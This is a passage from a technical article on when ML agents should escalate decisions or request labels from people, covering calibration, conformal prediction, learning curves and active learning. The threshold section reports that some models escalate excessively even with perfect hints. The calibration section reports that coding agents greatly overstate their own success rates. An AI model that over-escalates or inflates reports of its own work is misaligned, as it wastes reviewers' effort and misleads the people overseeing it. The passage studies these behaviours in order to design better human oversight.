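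$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \le 1 - c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the cost of rejecting that input as a fraction of the cost of an error. Setting $c(x)$ to $c_\ell/c_w$ gives the threshold for a perfect reviewer.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes ambiguity and novelty as two different reasons for a classifier to use the reject option, which means declining to make a prediction. "My boiler is making that noise again" is ambiguous, and more training data won't help if the text doesn't contain the answer. A complaint about a product launched last week is novel, and the classifier may be confidently wrong about it because its training data contained nothing similar. The usual remedy for novelty is a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before it reaches the classifier.

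Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The complaint company has another reason to use separate thresholds, since wrongly marking a gas leak as routine does far more harm than wrongly marking a billing query as urgent.

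The reject option treats the person as a fixed cost. Learning to defer adds an estimate of how likely that person is to be right about the case at hand. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if the expert's time is free, the system should defer when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \le P(M = Y \mid x)$$

where $M$ is the expert's answer and $Y$ the correct one. The right-hand side is $q$, now varying from case to case. Charging for the expert's time subtracts $c(x)$ from it, which gives the earlier formula with both quantities depending on the case. The expert may also know things the model cannot see. A member of staff might remember visiting the customer's house, for example.

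Mozannar and Sontag show that deferral can fail when the classifier is trained alone and each case then goes to whichever of the classifier and the expert has the higher estimated confidence. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the classifier is too simple to handle both. Trained alone on all the data, the classifier does badly on both groups. It would do better to learn the smaller group and leave the other to the expert. They get this behaviour by training classification and deferral together, with "defer" as one more class the model can output. The advantage should be greatest when data or model capacity is limited, so a company using a large language model may gain less from it.

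More recent work lets the system choose among several experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) also has the system choose what information to give the expert, and counts a fee for each. If the date question came with the old database's documentation, an engineer might answer it in five minutes, which would cut the cost of asking and raise the threshold.

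### The thresholds language models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models follow the cost rule for escalation. They used four datasets of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. As a side check, they also used a dataset of moral dilemmas for driverless cars, where models escalated at least 68 per cent of cases.

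Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate. The prompt usually included a hint from a simple statistical model, such as that the lender approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared hints of different accuracy to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below gives the cost ratio that would justify each threshold.

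| Model | Implicit threshold | A mistake would have to cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times a review |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No ratio justifies it |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No ratio justifies it |

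A threshold over 100 per cent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect hint. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious than its smaller counterpart, so size did not predict caution. Some models' escalation rates also rose and fell as accuracy increased, so a single threshold simplifies their behaviour. Newer models will have different thresholds, but a company that swaps one model for another could still unintentionally change how often its agent escalates.

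To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and compared each escalation rate with the earlier curve. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The measure is indirect, since removing the hint might change a model's behaviour for other reasons. It does show that averages can hide large errors. The accuracy implied by GPT-5-mini's escalation rates averaged 80 per cent, close to its real accuracy of 78 per cent, but in individual conditions the implied figure ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

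They then tried to move two of the models to a 75 per cent threshold, which is correct when a mistake costs four times as much as a review. The table shows how often each model made the correct choice between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

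Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it was also allowed to reason. Reasoning alone didn't help because, although it made Qwen's predictions more accurate, it also made Qwen escalate less.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, computed the error rate, multiplied it by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The model then chose correctly almost every time. Under the original wording, it scored 100 per cent on all four datasets, including the film ratings, which were not used in training.

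This result is narrow because the hint supplied $p$, leaving the model only a subtraction, a multiplication and a comparison. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84 per cent on the two datasets tested. It made up an accuracy, typically 75 to 85 per cent, and then did the arithmetic correctly. The 84 per cent average overstates the model's ability, because it includes cost ratios as high as 50, where any accuracy below 98 per cent leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters, the model was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning taught it the formula but not how to estimate $p$. The complaint agent would have to make that estimate itself, because nobody will tell it how likely it is to have picked the right date column.

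### Getting a usable probability

An agent is calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. Coding agents have been far from calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models review finished solutions to 100 software tasks, each solution written by an agent built on the same model. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73 per cent success when the real rate was 35 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77 per cent against 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61 per cent against 27. At a threshold of 0.60, none of these average predictions would have triggered escalation.

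Recalibration easily corrects average confidence, but it cannot separate good work from bad if the original scores don't. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the success rate observed on past cases, cut GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Given one success and one failure, though, the three models rated the success higher only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. After recalibration, such an agent would report nearly the same low probability for everything, so the escalation policy would switch from never asking a person to always asking.

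*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds agents overconfident, but is more positive about ranking. It concludes that their scores are useful for ordering cases if they are not treated as probabilities. A company should therefore test on its own tasks how well the scores rank cases and how accurate they are as probabilities before relying on them for either purpose.

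Asking the reviewing models to look for bugs lowered their confidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about as much for good solutions as for bad ones, so the drop didn't help tell them apart. The other two models' confidence fell more for bad solutions, as a company would want, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

Falling confidence during a run was no better as a trigger for escalation, because Claude's confidence fell in 97 per cent of cases, by similar amounts whether the task succeeded or failed. Shaikh had more success with a running estimate built from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The estimate was no better than chance at the start of a run, but by the end it ranked successes above failures 76 per cent of the time. Shaikh's tasks were shorter and easier, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that these probabilities are worth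 collecting as well as an agent's statements about its confidence.

### Keeping the threshold out of the prompt

Writing a threshold into the agent's instructions is the simplest way to set one, but it works badly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to answer factual questions only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated figure. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so frequent abstention did not show that the models were following the threshold.

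Larger models can have the same problem. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only when it is at least 90 per cent confident, but the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. When a program applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on a set of very hard questions. They still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because their stated confidence was too high.

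DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's prompts supplied the accuracy, so the improvement they got from stating costs doesn't contradict these results. Moon found two models that responded when told the probability that an answer was right but hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

Models have some internal threshold for abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, with no threshold in its instructions, abstained half the time when its confidence was 38.6 per cent. That threshold would be right if a mistake cost 1.6 times as much as abstaining, but it is far too low when a mistake costs $300 and a review costs $30.

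Training the threshold into the model is fragile too. Moon fine-tuned one model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not used in training. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

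A better arrangement is to have the model supply a score and have ordinary code recalibrate it and compare it with the threshold. In Moon's tests, models used this way answered 46, 17 and 4 per cent of questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, so the threshold at least controlled how often they answered. This arrangement clearly beat the prompt only at 0.5. Using code also makes the policy easy to change. If the price of computing doubles, someone can edit $c_w$ without changing the model.

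### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to choose a cut-off that limits the error rate. It does not require the model's scores to be real probabilities. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for a robot that might be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. A language model lists possible actions and scores each one. The method then works as follows:

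1. Collect $N$ past situations in which the right action is known, and for each one compute 1 minus the score the model gave to that action.
2. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is the failure rate the user will accept. Call it $\hat{k}$.
3. In a new situation, keep every action that scores at least $1-\hat{k}$. If one remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise a person decides.

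With 400 past cases and a 10 per cent failure rate, $\hat{k}$ is the 361st number. If that number is 0.70, the agent keeps every option that scores at least 0.30. If the complaint agent scores three date columns at 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05, it keeps the first two and asks the engineer to choose between them. Ren and colleagues report that their robots needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than with other methods.

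The guarantee depends on new situations statistically resembling past ones and on the person always answering correctly. In work with several steps, an early action changes what comes later, so Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and use the lowest score in each. For an ML agent, one calibration example would then be an entire job, and 400 of those are expensive to collect and label.

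*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) offers a simpler procedure for an agent that has a single answer and must either submit it or hold it back. Given $n$ past cases and a limit $\alpha$ on wrong submissions, the procedure computes $j = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, ranks the past wrong answers from least to most uncertain, and puts the cut-off at the $j$th. With 400 cases and a 5 per cent limit, $j$ is 20, so at most 19 of the past mistakes would have been submitted. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this reduced wrong submissions from 30.3 to 5.8 per cent of problems.

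That 5.8 per cent is a share of all the problems, including those the system declined to answer. It answered 16.6 per cent correctly and 5.8 per cent wrongly, so about one in four of its answers was wrong. A company that needs each action to be at least 90 per cent likely to be right could meet a limit of this kind and still lose money on many of its agent's actions.

Limiting the error rate among accepted answers is closer to what the company needs, but it can be costly. If an agent is wrong at rate $\mu$ and the target is $\alpha$, even a perfect method of spotting mistakes must hold back a share of at least

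$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

Kotte recommends first computing the minimum share of outputs that must be held back, in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). For one model that extracted names from text with a 24 per cent error rate, meeting a 10 per cent error target meant holding back at least 15.6 per cent of its outputs. Real confidence scores are imperfect, so the actual share will be higher. If reviewers can't handle that many, the company needs a better agent or a looser target.

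Calibration can also fail when the work changes. Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Moon found that a threshold calibrated on one set of trivia questions did worse on another set than never answering. If the company starts selling a new product, it should assume last year's calibration no longer holds until it has checked a fresh sample.

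All of these guarantees are averages over many cases. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) try to estimate reliability for each decision from similar past cases. Their system finds the past cases most like the new one and calculates the share it got right. It lowers that share to allow for how much those cases may differ from the new one and for how few there are, and acts only if the result clears the threshold. It handled up to 84 per cent of questions without a person, reached 96 per cent accuracy on those it acted on, and deferred on harder benchmarks. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how similar the cases are, which a company can test but not prove.

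The allowance for small samples is so large that, with the paper's settings, even an agent that had been right on every similar past case would need about 300 of them to clear a threshold of 0.90. A company can collect that many for a decision its agent makes every day, such as whether a customer has sent the same complaint twice. It won't have 300 database reorganisations to learn from, so for the date column, the $5 check against the email timestamps is a better safeguard than any estimate of the agent's confidence.

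## Deciding whether more labelled data is worth requesting

The escalation threshold for single decisions, such as a question about a date column, doesn't cover buying a batch of new labels, because new labels change the classifier and so affect every complaint it sorts afterwards. Before asking staff to label more complaints, the agent has to check that a shortage of labels is what limits the classifier's performance, then work out whether the labels would cost less than the errors they prevent.

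### Is a shortage of labels the problem?

An agent can test directly whether more labels would help by training the same model on growing random subsets of the labels it has and measuring the error each time on the same held-back complaints. Suppose the complaint classifier gets 20 per cent wrong with 1,000 labels and 12.5 per cent wrong with 4,000. The error is still falling, so more labels would probably help. If it had stopped falling at 2,000, the agent would have to look for another cause of the remaining errors.

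| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Train on growing subsets | Held-back error is still falling at the largest size |
| Model too small | Train a larger model on the same labels | Error falls on training and held-back complaints alike |
| Wrong objective | Compare the model's offline score with live results | The score improves but live results don't |
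| Noisy labels | Two people relabel 200 complaints without seeing the old labels | They agree with each other but often not with the old labels |
| Weak features | Staff label a sample from the text alone, then again with the customer's file | They can decide only with the file |
| Changed data | Label 200 recent complaints and test on them | Error is much higher than on older complaints |

One of these causes can be mistaken for another. A model that is too small stops improving early, even if more labels would help a larger one, so the agent should repeat the subset test with a larger model before concluding from a flat curve that it has enough labels. More data may also fail to correct a wrong objective. Li and colleagues describe Meta's search-bar model, which trains on hundreds of millions of examples. More examples would not have fixed its click measure, which rewarded the wrong predictions.

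Noisy labels put a floor under the measured error. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, present Snoopy, a tool that estimates this floor before anyone pays for a long model search. The floor is the Bayes error rate, the error of the best possible classifier for the given inputs. If annotators pick a share $\rho$ of the labels at random from $C$ classes, the floor rises from $R$ to

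$$R + \rho\left(1 - \frac{1}{C} - R\right)$$

Suppose the best possible classifier would misjudge 2 per cent of complaints, and staff assigned one test label in 16 at random. The lowest measured error rate any model could achieve would then be 5 per cent. The extra three percentage points come from wrong test labels, so correcting those labels would remove the extra error without any change to the model.

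To estimate the floor, Snoopy gives each test example the label of the most similar training example and counts the errors. If the error rate on a two-class task is $r$, the estimated floor is $r/(1+\sqrt{1-2r})$. An $r$ of 18 per cent gives a floor of 10 per cent, so a target of 5 per cent would be unrealistic. Snoopy repeats the estimate with several pre-trained representations of the data and keeps the lowest, because a poor representation makes a task look harder than it is. Renggli and colleagues warn that Snoopy can still be wrong about whether a target is realistic. A high floor also doesn't show whether the labels are noisy or the text lacks the answer, so the agent needs people to relabel a sample.

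Changed data calls for new labels only in some cases. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the rise in error between old data $P$ and new data $Q$ into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder mix}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed answers}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new cases}}$$

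$R_P$ and $R_Q$ are the model's average error on a given input in the old and new data, respectively, and $S$ covers the inputs common to both. The method finds $S$ by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and giving most weight to inputs that this classifier cannot confidently identify as old or new.

Their example is a model that predicts employment. It was 70 per cent accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment the model already predicted poorly, giving those people more weight in the existing training data may be enough. If similar people have different chances of a job in the two states, the model needs fresh Maryland labels or an extra feature. If Maryland has groups that West Virginia lacks, the labels should come from those groups. At the complaint company,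 a new product leads to kinds of complaint the classifier has not seen, while a new promise of same-day repairs changes the correct label for familiar complaints.

### Fitting the learning curve

Once the agent has ruled out the other causes, it can estimate how much further the error would fall. The usual formula for a learning curve is

$$\text{error}(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $c$ is the floor, $a$ sets the size of the excess error above the floor, and $b$ sets how fast that excess shrinks. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives one reason to expect this shape. If every kind of situation were equally common, the share a learner had not yet met would fall exponentially. When a few kinds are common and many are rare, it falls as a power law, which is much slower. Complaints are probably closer to the second case, since the agent soon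 has plenty of billing queries and each later batch contains fewer complaints of an unfamiliar kind.

Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, set out a procedure for using such a curve:

1. Train on up to ten growing subsets of the existing data and record each score.
2. Choose the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that minimise the squared differences between the curve and the scores.
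3. Solve for the number of examples at which the curve reaches the target.
4. Collect that many, retrain, add the new score to the record and fit the curve again.

In the third step, the number of labels needed to reach a target error $L$ is $((L-c)/a)^{-1/b}$. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) uses this formula to plan collections of satellite images. If the complaint classifier has a floor $c$ of 5 per cent, an exponent $b$ of 0.5 and an error 15 points above the floor at 1,000 labels, $a$ is about 4.74. Reaching 10 per cent error then takes 9,000 labels. Reaching 6 per cent takes 225,000, more than all the complaints the company receives in a year, and no number of labels is enough to reach 5 per cent.

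### What the next label is worth

The company doesn't need a target if it can put a price on each error. Let $N$ be the number of complaints the classifier will sort, $v$ the average cost of an error and $k$ the price of a label. The cost that depends on the number of labels is

$$k\,n + N v\,a\,n^{-b}$$

and it is lowest at

$$n^* = \left(\frac{a\,b\,N v}{k}\right)^{1/(1+b)}$$

The totals below are for one year with 200,000 complaints, at $1 per error and $0.50 per label. All 4,000 existing labels are counted as training data.

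| Labels | Error rate | Labelling cost | Cost of excess errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 12.5% | $2,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 |
| 9,650 | 9.8% | $4,800 | $9,700 | $14,500 |
| 16,000 | 8.8% | $8,000 | $7,500 | $15,500 |

The agent should therefore request about 5,650 more labels. They would cost about $2,800 and prevent about $5,300 of errors in the first year. At 4,000 labels, one more label prevents about $1.90 of errors. By 9,650 labels, that falls to $0.50, the price of a label. Errors at the floor, which more labels cannot reduce, cost another $10,000 a year.

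The answer depends heavily on how long the company will use the classifier. If it plans to replace the classifier in three months, only 50,000 complaints count, so the best total is about 3,800 labels and the agent should request none. If it plans to keep the classifier for two years, the best total is about 15,300. The agent can measure the curve, but it needs a person to tell it how long the company will keep the classifier and how much an error costs.

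### When the curve is wrong

Two measurements cannot determine three unknowns. Each curve below passes exactly through 20 per cent error at 1,000 labels and 12.5 per cent at 4,000.

| Floor | Exponent | Predicted error at 2,000 labels | Labels to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.34 | 15.8% | 7,760 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 15.6% | 5,650 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 15.0% | 2,320 |

A measurement at 2,000 labels would be too noisy to show whether the curve with an error floor of 0 per cent or the one with a floor of 5 is right. With 400 test complaints, chance alone typically moves the measured error by about 1.8 points. Cross-validation, which rotates the test set so that each labelled complaint is tested once, reduces this to about 0.6 points, which is still too much to tell the curves apart.

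The mistake would cost the company little in this case, because total cost changes slowly near its minimum. If the agent buys 5,650 labels, the company overpays by about $150 when the true floor is 0 per cent and by about $570 when it is 10 per cent.

A curve that flattens beyond the measured range is a bigger risk. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) fitted learning curves to large tabular datasets, using training sets of at least 10,000 examples. The exponents ranged from 0.006 for delivery times to 0.34 for financial trading data, all well below 0.5. Complaints are text, so these values may not apply to them. But if the exponent dropped to 0.18 after 4,000 labels, the best request would be about 1,160 labels, and buying 5,650 would leave the company about $630 worse off than buying none. If the exponent dropped below about 0.13, the agent should not request any labels.

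Some curves don't follow the formula at any size. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained 28 learning methods on 265 datasets and found significant irregularities in about 14 per cent of the curves. In some, the error rose as the data grew, and in others it dropped suddenly after a long plateau. The share of irregular curves was 1.9 per cent for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, but 28 per cent for a basic neural network and 38 per cent for linear discriminant analysis, a simple statistical classifier. The formula also fitted the irregular curves less well.

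Theory predicts that the error of the simple statistical classifier peaks when the number of training examples equals the number of features. An agent that used 1,000 features and first measured error at 1,000 labels could mistake the drop in error after that peak for rapid learning. It should measure error at several training-set sizes and check for a rise before fitting a curve.

### Buying labels in rounds

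Mahmood and colleagues showed that small errors in a fitted learning curve can lead to large errors in the amount of data requested. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, their model needed about 900,000 images to reach 67 per cent accuracy. Curves fitted to 600,000 images gave accuracy predictions at 900,000 that were off by only 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

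Predicting accuracy more closely did not guarantee a better estimate of how much data to request. When the study fitted curves to a tenth of ImageNet, an arctangent formula predicted accuracy with a typical error of 3 points, compared with 24 for the power law, but it would have led to a request for about 4.5 million images in the first round. The power law tended to underestimate the data needed. In its worst case on ImageNet, using it yielded 43 per cent of the required data after one round and 85 per cent after five. Aiming slightly above the target, by a margin tuned on an earlier task, raised the five-round figure to 107 per cent. The study recommends planning for up to five rounds.

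In a follow-up the same year, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, added prices. Their method, Learn-Optimize-Collect, refits the curve to many random resamples of the measurements, which gives a probability $F(q)$ that $q$ examples will be enough. With one round left and $q_0$ examples in hand, it minimises

$$k(q - q_0) + P\,(1 - F(q))$$

where $P$ is the penalty for missing the target. In simulations on ImageNet with five rounds, the plain power law missed its target in 56 per cent of cases and the new method in 2 per cent. When the new method succeeded, it spent about 10 per cent more than the minimum. With a single round it still missed in 37 per cent of cases. The simulated penalty equalled the price of at least a million examples, which favours buying too much. On a road-scene task, the method's single-round successes cost about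 three times the minimum.

The complaint company has no such penalty, since each error costs about the same as the last. The agent can still use the resampling step, calculate each order's total cost under every resampled curve, and choose the order with the lowest average cost.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that, for chest X-rays, the slope of the curve at 50 examples correlated strongly with the model's eventual performance. This correlation can help rank tasks by expected performance, but it doesn't show that the curve accurately predicts how many labels a task needs. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a review, describes the accuracy of extrapolation as variable.

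All three complaint curves in the table above justify at least 2,300 more labels. The agent can therefore ask for 2,000 with some confidence, retrain, and then decide whether to ask for more.

### Using other data instead

The company already holds about 196,000 unlabelled complaints from the past year. Semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, for instance by treating the model's most confident predictions as labels. In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had agents write such programs for image classification. The agents' best program beat the best of six human-designed methods in 8 of 12 settings, by up to 21.8 percentage points.

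That comparison used test labels to identify the best program, which an agent short of labels couldn't do. Choosing by the agent's own feedback score lost up to 47 points. Lin and colleagues then used half the labels for choosing between programs instead of for training. This raised accuracy by 19 to 26 points on images of diabetic eye disease, where the label-free score had failed, but usually lowered it by a few points where that score already worked. An agent with many candidate models may therefore need labels for testing more than for training.

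Other tests used wildlife footage. With a tenth of the labelled data, the agents came close to an expert fish detector trained on all of it. Agents without access to the unlabelled images did about as well, so the improvement probably came from better engineering. On antelope footage, the agents only matched the experts' method trained on the same reduced data.

An agent can also look for data elsewhere. *DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the training program and lets the agent change only the data. In some steps, the agent searches the web for datasets and adds them to a shared pool. In others, it selects, cleans and combines data from the pool, trains a model and records the score. A shared memory lets it reuse what worked in later steps. On a set of machine-learning competitions, the share of entries good enough for a medal rose from 36 to 68 per cent. In a second test,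 the agent had to find all the data for teaching a small language model seven skills. The average score rose from 8.5 to 31.2 per cent, compared with 46.9 per cent for the version human experts had tuned.

The share of the gain that came from outside data varied. On ten of the competitions, the full system won nine medals. It won eight without the search for external datasets and five without the memory, the same number as before the system started. A difference of one medal is weak evidence, but it suggests that most of the gain there came from making better use of the data provided. Searching is still worth trying first, because each step costs about 2 cents in language-model fees and takes about 21 minutes. However, DataMaster never asks a user for labels, and no public dataset contains the complaint company's rule on threats to close an account.

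The remaining alternative is to generate examples. *Autodata* (2026) describes an agent that writes training data, analyses its weaknesses and revises it until it is good enough. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured how far generated examples can replace human ones in fact-checking and question answering. Replacing up to 90 per cent of the human data usually lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10 per cent lowered it much more. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human ones reliably gave better results than using generated data alone.

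On one dataset, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding more than 17,000 generated ones, or about 85 for each human example. At $0.50 per human label, generated examples would have to cost less than 0.6 cents each to be cheaper. On another dataset, it typically took only about 240 generated examples to match the 200 human ones. Most of the generated examples came from GPT-3.5, and current models may do better, but the complaint agent will probably still need some labels from people who know what the company means by "urgent".

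### How agents decide to ask for labels

A few systems do send labelling work to people. *CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that runs a labelling project across language models, small trained models and human workers. One agent estimates the confidence of each label, another tracks costs, and a scheduler decides who labels what next. People receive a varied selection of the items with the least certain labels, in batches of 5 per cent of the dataset. The project ends when the money or the permitted rounds run out, or when every label reaches the confidence target (0.99 by default).

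In one project on disaster-related posts, each human batch cost about $2.70 and raised label accuracy by 2.7 to 2.9 points. Each round by a vision-language model cost about $1.40 and added 0.2 to 0.3 points. Human labels improved accuracy more than four times as much per dollar.

*ACT as Human* (2025) uses one model to label everything and a second to estimate which labels are wrong. People then check the most likely errors, up to a fixed budget. *LAUD* (2025) collects labels to start training, in each training round and for the final test. Either a person or a language model can provide them, depending on how much label noise the user can accept.

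None of these systems appears to estimate how much the next batch of labels would improve the finished model and compare that with the batch's price. CrowdAgent comes closest, since it compares annotators by cost and performance, but it measures the accuracy of the labels, which only partly determines the model's accuracy. Learn-Optimize-Collect, by Mahmood and colleagues, weighs the cost of labels against the model's performance, but it is a method for human planners. An ML agent could run the same calculation with little extra work because it already trains and tests models.

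### What a good request contains

The reviewer needs enough information to approve the request, reduce it or turn it down. The complaint agent might write:

> I'd like 2,400 complaints labelled by Friday week, at a cost of $1,200, with 2,000 for training and 400, drawn at random, for testing. The error rate fell from 20 to 12.5 per cent as the number of labels grew from 1,000 to 4,000. The new training labels should prevent errors costing $1,700 to $3,200 over the next year, assuming $1 per error and no change of classifier. A larger model did not help, and two members of staff disagreed with only 6 of 200 old labels. Depending on the results, I may ask for up to 5,800 more labels. Without new labels, the current classifier will stay in service.

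The range matters because two measurements leave much of the curve uncertain, which a single figure would hide. Stating the assumptions lets the reviewer correct them, and listing the failed alternatives saves the reviewer from suggesting them. The test complaints must be sampled at random so that the measured error reflects the error on the complaints customers send. The training complaints can be chosen deliberately, because a model learns more from some examples than from others.

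Labellers need instructions too. These should define "urgent" and use examples to settle borderline cases, such as a threat to close an account. CrowdAgent drafts such guidelines for its language-model annotators from their past mistakes, and the same approach should work for people. CrowdAgent also mixes in items with known answers, without identifying them, to measure each annotator's accuracy. Including 100 such items would add $50 to the complaint agent's bill and could help it find unreliable labels before training on them.

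## Choosing which examples people should label

Suppose the complaints manager approves the 2,000 training labels. The company holds about 196,000 unlabelled complaints, so staff will read roughly one in a hundred, and the agent has to decide which. It could draw them at random or use active learning, in which the system chooses the examples itself to try to reach the same accuracy with fewer labels.

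### The loop

Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Selection to Generation*, describe active learning as a repeating cycle. For the complaint agent it would run like this:

1. Train the classifier on the labels the company already has.
2. Run it on the unlabelled complaints and score each one for how useful its label would be.
3. Select a batch, say 200 complaints.
4. Send the batch to staff for labelling.
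5. Add the new labels to the training set and retrain.
6. Stop if the budget has run out or more labels no longer help. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Small batches let each choice draw on an up-to-date model, but they mean more waits between rounds. Those waits may not matter much. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed language-technology practitioners and found that more than half would accept a one-day wait. The complaint agent could retrain overnight and have a batch ready each morning.

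### Scoring a complaint

Uncertainty selection picks the examples on which the model's predictions are least certain. *Guess-and-Learn (G&L)* (2025) lists the usual scores for measuring uncertainty. The margin is the gap between the two highest class probabilities, $p_1 - p_2$, and a small margin means high uncertainty. Entropy, $-\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$, takes every class into account and is highest when all are equally likely.

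With only two classes, these scores always rank complaints the same way. The rankings can differ once there are three classes, so suppose the company splits its complaints into emergencies, same-day jobs and routine matters.

| Complaint | Emergency | Same day | Routine | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There's a funny smell by the meter" | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
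| "Your engineer never turned up" | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| "You charged me twice in March" | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Margin selection sends staff the example about the smell first, while entropy selection starts with the one about the missed appointment. Margin selection suits this company better because the company most needs the classifier to learn to tell emergencies from same-day jobs.

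Disagreement selection picks examples on which several models, or several runs of one model, give different predictions. BALD, a common version, runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Its score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every run gives "urgent" a probability of 0.5, the score is 0, because all the runs rate the text as equally ambiguous. If half the runs give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the score is 0.53 bits. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, but only in the second can a label help resolve a disagreement between runs.

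Neither approach prevents repetition. After a storm, the 200 most uncertain complaints might all concern the same power cut. Diversity selection instead chooses examples that differ from one another. Core-set picks examples far from anything already labelled, while BADGE combines diversity with uncertainty.

### Does choosing beat a random draw?

In a survey by Romberg and colleagues covering 33 recent active learning projects, most of which used uncertainty selection, 28 of the 33 respondents said they would use active learning again. But Romberg and colleagues recruited partly among researchers who had published on the subject, and respondents' satisfaction doesn't show how well labeling randomly chosen examples would have worked.

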